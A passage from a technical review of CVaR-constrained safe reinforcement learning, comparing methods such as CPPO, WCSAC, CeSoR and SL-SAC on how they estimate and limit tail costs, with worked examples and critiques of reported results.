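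The theorem covers the limit of infinitely many iterations. It doesn't bound how badly the policy violates the constraint during training or when training stops, and a much better policy may exist elsewhere. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, also object that such schemes are slow, pointing out that the slowest learning rate in a similar three-speed algorithm by Borkar and Jain determines how fast the whole algorithm converges. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) needs only two speeds, one for the policy and a slower one for λ, because it estimates the CVaR and its gradient from simulations at each step.

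Chow and colleagues also give versions that learn after every step, because whole-episode estimates are noisy when episodes are long. They add a running budget to the state, which starts at η and shrinks as cost accumulates. If the budget is negative at the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty of λ/α times the amount below zero. The CVaR problem then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which a critic can predict future penalties. The budget also lets the policy take account of the cost so far, which the best policy under a CVaR constraint may depend on. For example, a robot that has used 18 of a budget of 20 may have reason to act differently from one in the same place that has used none.

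### How many episodes carry a signal

Tamar and colleagues derived the gradient of CVaR itself, for use as an objective or inside a constraint. They work with the lowest payoffs. For the highest costs, their formula reads

> ∇CVaR_α(C) = E[ (C − VaR_α(C))·g | C ≥ VaR_α(C) ].

The penalty part of the policy update above has the same form once η has reached the VaR. To estimate the gradient from a batch, their algorithm sorts the costs, takes the αN-th highest (rounding αN up) as the VaR, and uses only the episodes at or above it:

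> (1/(αN))·Σ (Cᵢ − VaR estimate)·gᵢ, over episodes with Cᵢ ≥ VaR estimate.

Subtracting the VaR is essential because changing the policy also changes which episodes belong to the worst fraction. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst episodes without this subtraction can give an arbitrarily large error, however many samples there are. The bias of their own estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and they prove that it converges to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow.

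For a batch of 1,000 episodes with continuously varying costs, the numbers are as follows.

| | alpha = 0.1 | alpha = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected episodes beyond the true VaR | 100 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 9.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the batch contains none | practically 0 | 37% |
| Non-zero terms in the estimator of Tamar and colleagues | 99 | 0 |
| Batch size for an expected 100 tail episodes | 1,000 | 100,000 |

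The batch gives no gradient because, at alpha = 0.001, the estimated VaR is the cost of the worst episode, and subtracting that cost from itself leaves zero. The algorithm of Chow and colleagues avoids this cancellation by carrying η over from earlier batches, but more than a third of batches contain no episode beyond the true VaR. Collecting 100 tail episodes for one update would take 100,000 episodes, or 100 million steps at 1,000 steps per episode.

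A larger alpha doesn't help with losses much rarer than one in N episodes. Policy B, which loses 1,250,000 once in a million episodes, has a true CVaR of 25 at alpha = 0.05. In 999 out of 1,000 batches of 1,000 episodes, the disaster doesn't occur and the estimated CVaR is 0. When it does occur, the estimate is the average of the 50 highest costs, which is 25,000. After a million training episodes, there is still a 37% chance that the disaster has never occurred.

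One remedy is importance sampling, which generates bad episodes more often than they naturally occur and reduces their weight to compensate. Tamar and colleagues tested it on Tetris with alpha at 0.01 and only 200 games per batch, so the tail held two games, and training converged more than twice as fast. In their main experiment, with alpha at 0.05 and 1,000 games per batch, they compared CVaR training without importance sampling to ordinary policy-gradient training from the same starting policy. CVaR training gave a higher average score in the worst games but a lower average score overall. The CVaR-trained player avoided leaving deep wells, which can earn a large bonus when a piece fills them but raise the stack in the meantime.

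The shortage of tail episodes also makes it harder to evaluate a finished policy. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers simulations whose random components an evaluator can query separately. The method uses a pilot model to find the components whose uncertainty most affects the CVaR, then directs the remaining queries to them. It makes evaluating a fixed policy more efficient but does not train one.

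### CPPO: a limit on bad returns

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines the three updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The resulting method, CPPO, requires the average *reward* over the worst fraction of episodes to stay above a floor, β. It has no separate safety cost, so a robot that does something dangerous without losing reward doesn't violate the constraint.

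With alpha as the tail share, one iteration of CPPO proceeds as follows:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and record the total reward Dᵢ of each.
2. Estimate how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average action in that state, as PPO does.
3. Move η towards the reward that a fraction alpha of episodes fall below.
4. Take a PPO step on the policy, and also make the actions in episodes with Dᵢ below η less likely, in proportion to (λ/α)(η − Dᵢ).
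5. Raise λ if the estimated average of the worst episodes is below β, and lower it otherwise.
6. Update the model that predicts future reward from each state.
7. Set a new β from the latest returns.

(The detailed pseudocode seems to contain two sign errors. Taken literally, it would make the PPO objective worse in step 4 and the predictions worse in step 6. The policy gradient that Ying and colleagues derive in the main text has the right sign.)

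Step 7 of CPPO resets the floor β each round, because Ying and colleagues consider a fixed floor unreasonable while the policy is still improving. They set β to the average reward of the worst K episodes of the previous round, with K/N larger than alpha. If alpha is 0.1 and K/N is 0.2, the worst 10% of episodes must now do as well on average as the worst 20% did before. A policy that has stopped improving violates this requirement unless all its bad episodes are equally bad, so λ keeps rising. The moving floor keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst episodes, but it doesn't guarantee a particular limit, such as CVaR ≤ 25.

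Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method, with different random seeds, on each of five simulated locomotion tasks. They also implemented Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm with a neural network. The table gives average total reward and one standard deviation.

| Task | CPPO | PPO | Chow and Ghavamzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,515 ± 247 | 3,372 ± 301 | 7 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,681 ± 1,121 | 3,245 ± 947 | 929 ± 563 |
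| Walker2d | 3,194 ± 648 | 2,946 ± 944 | 597 ± 220 |
| Swimmer | 183 ± 46 | 122 ± 8 | 55 ± 19 |
| Hopper | 3,145 ± 158 | 2,726 ± 886 | 1,039 ± 21 |

CPPO has the highest average on every task, but with ten seeds only the Swimmer result is clearly better than PPO's. On the other four tasks, the gap is at most about 1.5 standard errors. The low scores in the last column probably have little to do with CVaR, since an unconstrained policy gradient did about as badly (13 on Ant and 888 on Hopper). Ying and colleagues attribute CPPO's lead over that method to better policy optimisation.

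They then changed the robot's mass or added random noise to its observations. CPPO kept a higher average reward than the other methods, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. This supports their claim that penalising bad episodes makes a policy more robust. But these comparisons all use average reward, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were or whether the policies met the constraint.

### Limiting the size of each step

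With a Lagrange multiplier, a policy can violate the constraint for a long time before λ grows large enough to correct it. Trust-region methods are instead designed to satisfy the constraint at every update. They allow only small changes to the policy and predict how each change will affect the CVaR before making it.

*TRC* (2023) starts from an upper bound on the CVaR of the new policy. The bound has two parts: an estimate based on episodes from the old policy, and a term that grows with the difference between the two policies. The second term is so cautious that it would permit only tiny steps, so TRC drops it and limits the difference directly. Each update then solves

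> maximise the predicted reward, subject to predicted CVaR ≤ d and KL(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and δ is a small number. To make the problem solvable, TRC replaces the reward and the CVaR by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. If no policy within reach meets the limit, TRC ignores reward for that update and only reduces the predicted CVaR.

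Without the second term, the predicted CVaR is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so an update can still break the constraint. The prediction also depends on TRC's assumption that total cost follows a normal distribution, which it uses to compute CVaR. This assumption avoids the shortage of tail episodes, because every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance, but it also fixes the shape of the tail in advance. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) reports that TRC can produce policies with high returns and "almost zero constraint violations", but a policy that seldom violates the limit can still incur a rare and very large loss.

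### When the algorithm never learns from success

Discarding most of a batch wastes data and can stop learning altogether, a problem that Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. They study algorithms that maximise the average reward of the worst episodes, such as the one by Tamar and colleagues.

Their example is a maze with a short path and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path demands a random payment that averages 32 points. The expected payment is 6.4 points, so the short path is better on average, but the long path is better for the worst 5% of episodes. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of these was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm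 never learned from them. In most batches, the agent in the worst episodes met no guard and never reached the target, so these episodes all had the same return of −32.

The gradient vanishes when all the returns in the tail are identical. Suppose alpha is 0.05 and the worst 25% of episodes all return −32. The estimated quantile is then −32, and every episode has weight zero, either because it lies outside the tail or because its return equals the quantile. The policy doesn't change, and the next batch has the same problem.

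Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. If the worst fraction β of episodes have equal returns and β is larger than alpha, they prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

> n·exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25, batches of 400 and a million updates, the bound puts the chance of escaping the plateau below one in ten million. Larger batches don't help, because an escape needs a batch in which fewer than a fraction α of the returns lie on the plateau, and such batches become rarer as the batch size N grows.

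A constrained problem is less exposed to this, because the reward part of the policy update uses all N episodes. In the Lagrangian method, a successful and safe episode still makes its own actions more likely. But the cost part can stall if more than a fraction alpha of episodes reach the maximum cost of 1,000 and η settles at that value. No episode then exceeds η, so every episode's penalty is zero. λ rises because the estimated CVaR is still far above the limit, but this has no effect because λ multiplies a penalty of zero. CPPO's extra term for bad episodes can stall in the same way, although its PPO step still uses the whole batch.

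### Remedies

Greenberg and colleagues propose an algorithm called CeSoR. It starts training with a tail level of 1, so that every episode counts, and lowers it steadily to α over the first 80% of training. It also makes the environment harder while the tail level is still high. A sampler learns which conditions produce bad returns, such as a guard who appears often and imposes a large penalty, and generates them more often. Importance weights correct for this oversampling. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient estimate falls by a factor of at least 1/α in the ideal case where the sampler draws exactly from the tail.

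CeSoR needed both the falling tail level and the sampler to learn the long path through the maze. With the falling tail level alone, the agent learned the short path because most of the training rewarded a good average. With the sampler alone, it still overlooked the long path.

The second task, driving, used an alpha of 0.01 and 400 episodes per batch, which leaves four episodes in the tail. The agent follows an erratic driver who brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse, even on CVaR, than a policy trained only for average reward. In the third task, allocating servers to user requests, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR kept five and added more when demand peaked, and its returns were better both on average and in the tail.

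*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but treats any return above a cap c as equal to c. The method then maximises the ordinary average of the capped returns. The connection with CVaR follows from the identity

> E[min(R, c)] = c − E[(c − R)⁺].

Maximising the left side means minimising the average shortfall below c, which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev problem with a fixed threshold. *Return Capping* proves that if c equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, both problems have the same solution. Early in training, the current policy usually does worse than the best CVaR policy, so more than a fraction alpha of its returns lie below the cap. In the maze, a cap of −10 would make a failed episode score 22 points less than any episode that reaches the cap, and the gradient would no longer vanish. Nobody knows the right cap beforehand, so the method adjusts it during training, but the user must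 supply a minimum.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) separates the two causes of the lost signal: the algorithm discards most episodes, and discrete rewards make the gradient vanish. It adds a second gradient that raises the quantile itself, using a learned model that predicts quantiles. It judges an earlier approach, which blends a policy trained for average reward with an adjustable one, to be effective mainly when the cautious action is also the best on average in most states. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) lowers the tail level gradually, as CeSoR does, in problems where the agent only decides when to stop. It estimates the quantile from each batch without an extra model. Its convergence guarantee covers updates at a fixed tail level, but not the phase when the level is changing.

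These remedies mostly target CVaR as an objective, but a designer could also lower the tail level gradually in a constraint, starting from a limit on the mean. Early policies would then have to meet only that weaker limit, which matters if training takes place on a real robot. Capping, gradual tail levels and quantile gradients learn only from episodes in the batch. A sampler like CeSoR's can produce rarer episodes, but only if the designer controls the training conditions and has included the dangerous ones in the sampler's range.

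## How do worst-case soft actor-critic and similar methods estimate the tail?

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) trains a distributional critic to predict the distribution of future cost from any state and action, then computes CVaR from that distribution. Every recorded step helps to train the critic, including steps from harmless episodes, so the method doesn't have to wait for a batch with enough bad episodes. But the constraint then applies to the predicted CVaR, which can be far from the true one.

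In the original 2021 version, Yang and colleagues modeled future cost with a normal distribution. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022), Yang, Simão and colleagues added a version that learns the quantiles of cost without assuming a shape, and compared the two.

### One update

WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as motor commands. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, meaning it learns from a replay buffer of steps taken by both the current policy and earlier versions of it. It also gives the policy a bonus for randomness, −ω·log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The bonus is larger for less likely actions, which keeps the policy exploring. The algorithm adjusts the weight ω to keep average randomness above a set minimum. Yang and colleagues advise a low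 minimum, or none, where safety matters, because random actions cause costs of their own.

After each stretch of acting in the environment, WCSAC draws a batch of steps from the buffer. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r, a cost c and the next state s′. One update then does the following:

1. It trains the reward critic, Q_R(s, a), towards r + γ·[Q_R(s′, a′) − ω·log π(a′|s′)]. Here a′ is an action that the current policy picks in s′, and γ is the discount factor, for example 0.99. There are two reward critics, and WCSAC uses the lower prediction because a single critic tends to overestimate.
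2. It trains the safety critic, so that the predicted distribution of cost from (s, a) matches c plus γ times the predicted distribution from (s′, a′). From this distribution it computes the CVaR, written Γ(s, a).
3. It changes the policy (the "actor") to lower the average of ω·log π(a|s) − Q_R(s, a) + λ·Γ(s, a).
4. It raises the multiplier λ if the average Γ in the batch is above the limit and lowers it otherwise.

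Training can become unstable when a critic's targets depend on its own current predictions, so the targets in steps 1 and 2 come from slowly updated copies of the networks.

Suppose two actions have an expected future cost of 1.5, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and the riskier one earns a reward of 11 instead of 10. If the penalty uses mean cost, the riskier action scores higher. At alpha = 0.1, the normal formula gives CVaRs of about 2.4 and 5.0. With a penalty of λ = 0.5 times CVaR, the safer action scores 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 and the riskier one 11 − 2.5 = 8.5, so the policy moves towards the safer action.

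WCSAC differs from the method of Chow and colleagues in two ways. First, it applies the limit to the cost still to come from every state in the batch, not only from the start of an episode. Second, Yang and colleagues usually give the multiplier the highest learning rate, whereas the convergence proof of Chow and colleagues requires it to change most slowly. Yang and colleagues chose the high rate because a slow multiplier took too long to make the policy safe, and they have no proof of convergence.

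Since the critic predicts discounted cost, the limit has to be discounted too. Yang and colleagues assume that cost builds up evenly over the episode, which turns a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps into about 2.5 when γ is 0.99. They acknowledge that real costs don't arrive evenly.

### The Gaussian safety critic

The Gaussian version has one network for the mean of future cost, Q_C, and another for its variance, V_C. The mean obeys the usual recursion, known as a Bellman equation:

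> Q_C(s, a) = c + γ·E[Q_C(s′, a′)].

The variance is the average squared cost minus the squared average. Writing the cost as c + γC′, where C′ is the cost from the next step on, and multiplying out the square gives

> V_C(s, a) = c² − Q_C(s, a)² + 2γc·E[Q_C(s′, a′)] + γ²·E[V_C(s′, a′)] + γ²·E[Q_C(s′, a′)²].

If Q_C is exact, most of the terms cancel and leave

> V_C(s, a) = γ²·( E[V_C(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_C(s′, a′)] ).

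Uncertainty about future cost therefore has two parts: the uncertainty that will remain after the next step, and the variation in expected cost across the states that step may lead to. For example, a robot might skid at a corner with probability 0.1, with a later cost of exactly 20 if it skids and zero if it doesn't. Ignoring the discount, the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.1 × 20² − 2² = 36. All of this variance comes from the second part, because the later cost is certain once it is known whether the robot skidded.

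WCSAC trains the mean network on the squared difference between prediction and target. For the variance network it uses the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Added together, these errors are the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, a measure of how far one would have to shift and stretch one curve to get the other. CVaR then follows from the closed form for a normal distribution:

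> Γ(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α]·√V_C(s, a),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of its cumulative distribution. The factor in brackets is 0 at alpha = 1, 0.80 at 0.5, 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.06 at 0.05. In effect, the constraint limits the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

### Where the normal formula goes wrong

Policies A and B both have a mean cost of 1.25 and a true CVaR of 25 at alpha = 0.05. They show how large the error can be even when the critic's estimates of the mean and variance are exact.

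| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and its probability | 25, one in 20 | 1,250,000, one in a million |
| Standard deviation | 5.4 | 1,250 |
| CVaR at 0.05 from the normal formula | 12.5 | 2,580 |
| True CVaR at 0.05 | 25 | 25 |

The formula gives half the true CVaR for A and about 100 times the true CVaR for B. For policies like these, whose loss in an episode is either zero or one fixed amount, it overestimates CVaR when fewer than about 1.2% of episodes are bad and underestimates it when the share is between 1.2% and 5%. With a limit of 25, WCSAC would accept a policy that loses 50 in one episode out of 20, although the policy's true CVaR is twice the limit.

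The error for B is on the safe side. A limit on the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations allows a one-in-a-million loss of at most about 12,100, while a true CVaR constraint allows one of 1,250,000. The Gaussian limit is lower because variance depends on the square of the loss, so doubling a rare loss requires cutting its probability to about a quarter to stay within the limit. If the variance is right, the Gaussian version is therefore stricter than CVaR about very rare disasters and more lenient about moderately rare ones.

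But the critic can only learn that variance from disasters in its replay buffer. A buffer of a million steps holds only 1,000 full-length episodes, so it would almost never contain a disaster from Policy B. Without one, the critic would estimate B's mean, variance and CVaR as zero.

### The quantile safety critic

The second version replaces the two networks with an implicit quantile network, which takes a state, an action and a number τ between 0 and 1 and estimates the τ-quantile of future cost. At τ = 0.9, this is the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. Varying τ lets one network describe the whole distribution, whatever its shape.

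Quantile regression trains it. Let δ be the target cost minus the predicted quantile. The basic loss is

> τ·δ if δ is positive, and (1 − τ)·|δ| if δ is negative.

At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily per unit as one that is too high. The prediction settles where only 10% of the targets lie above it, because the two kinds of error balance there. The target is c + γ·C_τ′(s′, a′), the immediate cost plus a discounted quantile from the next step. Both τ and τ′ are drawn independently at random.

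To get CVaR, WCSAC draws K values of τ evenly from the range 1 − α to 1 and averages the network's answers:

> Γ(s, a) ≈ (1/K)·Σ C_τₖ(s, a).

This is a sampled form of the integral that defines CVaR, so it needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. For Policy A, a well-trained network would return 25 for every τ above 0.95, and the average would be right. For Policy B, the disaster fills only the top millionth of the range of τ. With 32 sampled quantiles at alpha = 0.05, the samples miss the disaster more than 99.9% of the time, which makes the average zero, and otherwise the average is about 39,000. These estimates have a mean of 25, but even with a perfect network, almost no update would reflect the danger.

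To ease training, Yang and colleagues replace the basic loss with a squared loss, the Huber loss, for errors below a threshold, which they set at 1 in their robot experiments. They warn that this can bias the learned distribution but leave measuring the bias to later research. The bias may not be negligible, since the discounted limit in those experiments is only about 2.5. With squared errors, the network learns something between a quantile and a weighted mean, which would make the tail of a normal distribution look thinner than it is.

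### SpyGame

Yang and colleagues first tested both versions on a toy problem where the shape of the cost distribution is known. A spy chooses a risk level a from 0 to 1 for each of a series of missions. More risk brings more information (the reward) but leaves more traces (the cost). The cost of each mission is uniformly distributed between 0.5a and 1.5a. In one variant, every spy completes 100 missions, and the total cost is close to normally distributed because it is the sum of many independent amounts. In the other, spies whose average reward is 0.15 or less after five missions must retire, so the cost distribution has two peaks, one for short careers and one for long ones.

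The limit was 25 in the one-peaked game and 15 in the two-peaked game. Yang and colleagues trained each version for 30,000 steps, then ran 10,000 test episodes. With alpha at 1, both versions came close to the limit in both games. With alpha at 0.1, both met it in the one-peaked game, but the Gaussian version exceeded it in the two-peaked game. In that game, the Gaussian version was safe only when alpha was about 0.7 or higher, and its violations grew as alpha shrank.

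The quantile version met the limit at every alpha tested, and its margin grew at small alphas. Staying further below the limit than necessary reduces reward, and results at small alphas also varied more between training runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression may estimate the details of a distribution less accurately than its mean.

### Robots

The larger tests used three navigation tasks based on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. In the simplest, a robot has to reach a fixed goal while avoiding a single hazard. In PointGoal, it has to avoid several hazards and a vase. In CarButton, a car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and each method tried to keep either the mean cost or its CVaR at alpha = 0.5 below 25. Yang and colleagues trained ten policies per method and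 ran each for 100 episodes, so each figure below is based on 1,000 episodes.

| Method | PointGoal: reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CarButton: reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no constraint | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| PPO with a multiplier, mean | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian, mean | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
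| WCSAC, quantile, mean | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| WCSAC, Gaussian, CVaR | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| WCSAC, quantile, CVaR | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile version trained on CVaR kept the CVaR below 25 on both PointGoal and CarButton. This lowered its reward to about half that of its Gaussian counterpart on PointGoal and less than a tenth on CarButton, where a reward of 0.6 means that the car hardly did the task. On the simplest task, with a limit of 8, both versions met the constraint, with a CVaR of 7.3 for the Gaussian version and 7.2 for the quantile version.

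An alpha of 0.5 is also a mild test of tail safety, because a CVaR of 25 over the worst half of episodes would still allow one episode in 80 to reach the maximum cost of 1,000.

### Why the Gaussian version missed the limit

Yang and colleagues report that costs on PointGoal and CarButton were not normally distributed. The Gaussian version's multiplier soon settled at a small value, although the policy was still unsafe. The estimated CVaR had evidently dropped below the limit while the real one had not, so the pressure to improve safety disappeared. With the quantile critic, the multiplier swung widely early in training and then settled on a safe policy. They hypothesise that quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting.

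The shape of the tail cannot fully explain the Gaussian version's failure. The normal formula never subtracts from the predicted mean, so the estimated CVaR can be below the limit only if the predicted mean is too. Yet the actual means were 37.2 and 58.5, both above the limit. The Gaussian version also failed when it constrained only the mean, a case in which the formula does not use the variance. On PointGoal, the mean was 37.2 and the worse half averaged 38.3, which implies an average of about 36 for the better half. Costs were therefore too high across almost the whole distribution, and the tail was only slightly worse than the mean.

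The fault is more likely in the learned estimate of ordinary costs. The quantile version used the same discounting and the same kind of buffer but kept the mean within the limit on both tasks, so at least part of its advantage seems to come from better or more cautious estimates in general. SpyGame is stronger evidence about tail shape, because the Gaussian version failed there only when costs had two peaks and alpha was well below 1.

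Yang and colleagues state two limitations of their own: WCSAC cannot keep the agent safe during training, and convergence is unproven.

### Trust regions instead of a multiplier

Kim and Oh object to WCSAC's multiplier, which grows large if a policy violates the constraint badly early on and can leave WCSAC with an overly conservative policy. Their trust-region method, TRC, uses the same normal-distribution formula for CVaR but learns the mean and the mean square of future cost. It then gets the variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean square.

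TRC can only learn from fresh episodes. Off-policy TRC, their next version, predicts the CVaR of a new policy π′ from steps that an older policy μ took. For the mean cost, the prediction is

> J_C(π′) ≈ J_C(π) + E[ (π′(a|s)/μ(a|s))·A_C(s, a) ]/(1 − γ),

where π is the current policy and A_C(s, a) is the extra future cost of action a over what π would incur on average in state s. The ratio corrects for how often each policy chooses the action. A similar expression, with γ² in place of γ, predicts the mean square. Kim and Oh then put both into the normal formula and prove that, for normally distributed costs, the error of the result shrinks with the product of two distances: from the new policy to the current one, and from the new policy to the one that collected the data.

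Kim and Oh keep that error small by reducing the permitted step when the data are out of date. If the policy that collected the data differs from the current one by a full step (measured by the KL divergence), the next step can be at most 38% of the usual size. At ten times that difference, it can be at most 8%. They tested the method in simulation and on real robots and report that it met constraints quickly, with high returns and the fewest total constraint violations.

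*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extends the approach to robots with several limits at once, such as keeping their balance and saving energy. Its algorithm, SDAC, has a quantile critic that could supply CVaR directly, but it uses the learned quantiles only to compute a mean and a standard deviation. The constraint is still the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so SDAC would also put Policy A at 12.5.

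SDAC makes two other changes. An ordinary one-step target relies heavily on the critic's prediction for the next state, so the critic's errors feed back into training. SDAC reduces this bias, but adds noise, by mixing targets that use one, two, three or more recorded steps before falling back on a prediction. And when no policy within reach meets all the constraints, SDAC finds the smallest change that, to a first approximation, reduces every violation without breaking the other constraints. Kim and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to a safe policy in finite time if the constraints are convex in the policy's parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks.

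SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method to satisfy all constraints in locomotion tasks, and had 1.78 times fewer violations in Safety Gym tasks with one constraint. Like those for off-policy TRC, these headline figures measure how quickly the method learns to satisfy constraints and how often it violates them, not the average cost of the worst episodes.

### Adjusting the multiplier from real episodes

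Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, address the failure in which a critic's mistaken estimate turns off the safety pressure. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, keeps the quantile critic of WCSAC and still uses it to steer the policy. But it sets the multiplier from a window W of the costs of recent episodes:

> λ ← max( 0, λ + h·(CVaR_α of the costs in W − d) ), where h is a step size.

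If the costs in real episodes are too high, λ keeps rising regardless of the critic's predictions. Relying on real episodes brings back the shortage of tail episodes, but only for the multiplier λ. Keswani and colleagues use alpha = 0.5, so the worst half of the episodes in the window count toward the update. At alpha = 0.01 with a window of 100 episodes, λ would depend on only the single worst episode.

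SL-SAC's other new part concerns reward. It has three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to their updates (Langevin dynamics), which keeps them from all converging to the same poor solution. Keswani and colleagues also tried adding this noise to the cost critic's updates, but it made the quantile estimates unstable.

They also bound the error in the critic's CVaR. If the predicted quantiles are off by e on average (as a root mean square over all quantiles), then

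> |true CVaR_α − predicted CVaR_α| ≤ e/√α.

An e of 1 allows an error of 1.4 at α = 0.5, 4.5 at 0.05 and 32 at 0.001. Tightening the limit by e/√α would guarantee the constraint, but nobody can compute e without knowing the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues therefore keep the original limit and point to the critic's training loss, which falls quickly to a low level. This is weak evidence because the loss compares the critic to targets built from its own predictions and from episodes already seen, so a disaster that has never occurred doesn't affect it.

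A further theorem assumes that costs beyond the VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If the CVaR constraint also holds, the probability that the cost exceeds d is at most 0.37α for an exponential tail, and the bound is lower for heavier tails. Without the Pareto assumption, the bound is α. The theorem limits how often the cost exceeds d, but not by how much.

Keswani and colleagues compared SL-SAC with five other off-policy methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per method, 30 test episodes and a cost limit of 25. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, counting one tie with the quantile version of WCSAC. On the Walker2d speed-limit task, its mean cost was 5.1, compared with 29.1 for WCSAC, and it earned more reward. On PointGoal, WCSAC had a lower cost than SL-SAC (3.2 against 16.9) but also a lower reward (5.5 against 11.0). In a driving simulator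 with a limit of 0.1, no method met the limit, but SL-SAC came closest.

The results give only the mean cost and a ± figure, even though the method constrains CVaR. On the Hopper task, SL-SAC has a cost of 12.5 ± 23.4, which the table marks as safe. Keswani and colleagues describe the second number as a standard error across five runs, but five non-negative costs averaging 12.5 cannot have a standard error that large. If it is a standard deviation across trained policies or episodes, at least one policy or episode must have had a cost of 47 or more, nearly twice the limit.

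### Penalising disagreement between critics

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five cost critics that each predict only the mean, rather than modeling the spread of outcomes. Each critic sees a different random 80% of the data. Where the five disagree, the prediction depends on which steps were in the training data, so the policy should not rely heavily on it.

The method turns disagreement into a penalty with the Bachelier formula, which finance uses to price options and which gives the average amount by which a normal variable exceeds a threshold. This resembles the excess term in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, except that the variable here is the prediction of a randomly chosen critic and not the cost of an episode. Because the threshold moves with the critics' mean and standard deviation, the formula reduces to

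> penalty = 0.0145 × standard deviation of the five predictions

at the default settings. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula adds no information beyond the standard deviation.

The policy update then uses the reward advantage minus λ times a combination of predicted cost and this penalty, where λ depends on whether the *mean* cost exceeds its limit. When the mean constraint is comfortably met, λ is zero and the penalty disappears. Policy B would avoid the penalty both because its mean cost is low and because five critics trained on data without the disaster would agree in predicting none. Hou and colleagues say that BCPPO is not a tail constraint and gives no safety guarantee.

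Hou and colleagues report CVaR at alpha = 0.05 for seven methods on five tasks, with five runs each. They use an artificial cost, made up of a small penalty for large actions plus an occasional spike. On the Push1 navigation task, BCPPO had the highest average reward (0.72) and the lowest CVaR (0.198 per step). On each of the other tasks, at least one method beat BCPPO on reward or CVaR, but none beat it on both. Their reproduction of Gaussian WCSAC did badly on four tasks, and they warn against generalising from it. On the fifth, Hopper, it earned four times the reward of BCPPO, with a CVaR of about 0.016, roughly equal to the limit.

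It is unclear how much the disagreement penalty contributed. When Hou and colleagues removed it, CVaR got worse on two of three tasks and reward fell on the third. On the Ant task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the logged updates, so the penalty can hardly explain the result there. BCPPO did better on both reward and CVaR with 95% confidence in only three of the 30 comparisons with other methods, two of them against the WCSAC reproduction.

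In 18 of the 175 runs, the final policy met the limit on mean cost while its measured CVaR exceeded the same limit. The true number could be higher, because each policy was tested for only 20 episodes, so its measured CVaR at alpha = 0.05 is the cost of the worst episode. A disaster with a 1% chance of occurring in each episode would not appear in 82% of such tests.

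## How large are the tails of trained policies when they are measured?

Most papers on safe reinforcement learning report only mean cost, as Keswani and colleagues did for a method that constrains CVaR. Where researchers have measured the tail, the mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes has often been several times the limit. Training on CVaR can lower that figure, but a policy that meets the limit at the tail level used in training may exceed it over a smaller fraction of worst episodes. Researchers have almost no data on losses rarer than one episode in a hundred, and the benchmarks cap how large such losses could be.

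### Three tail levels on one task

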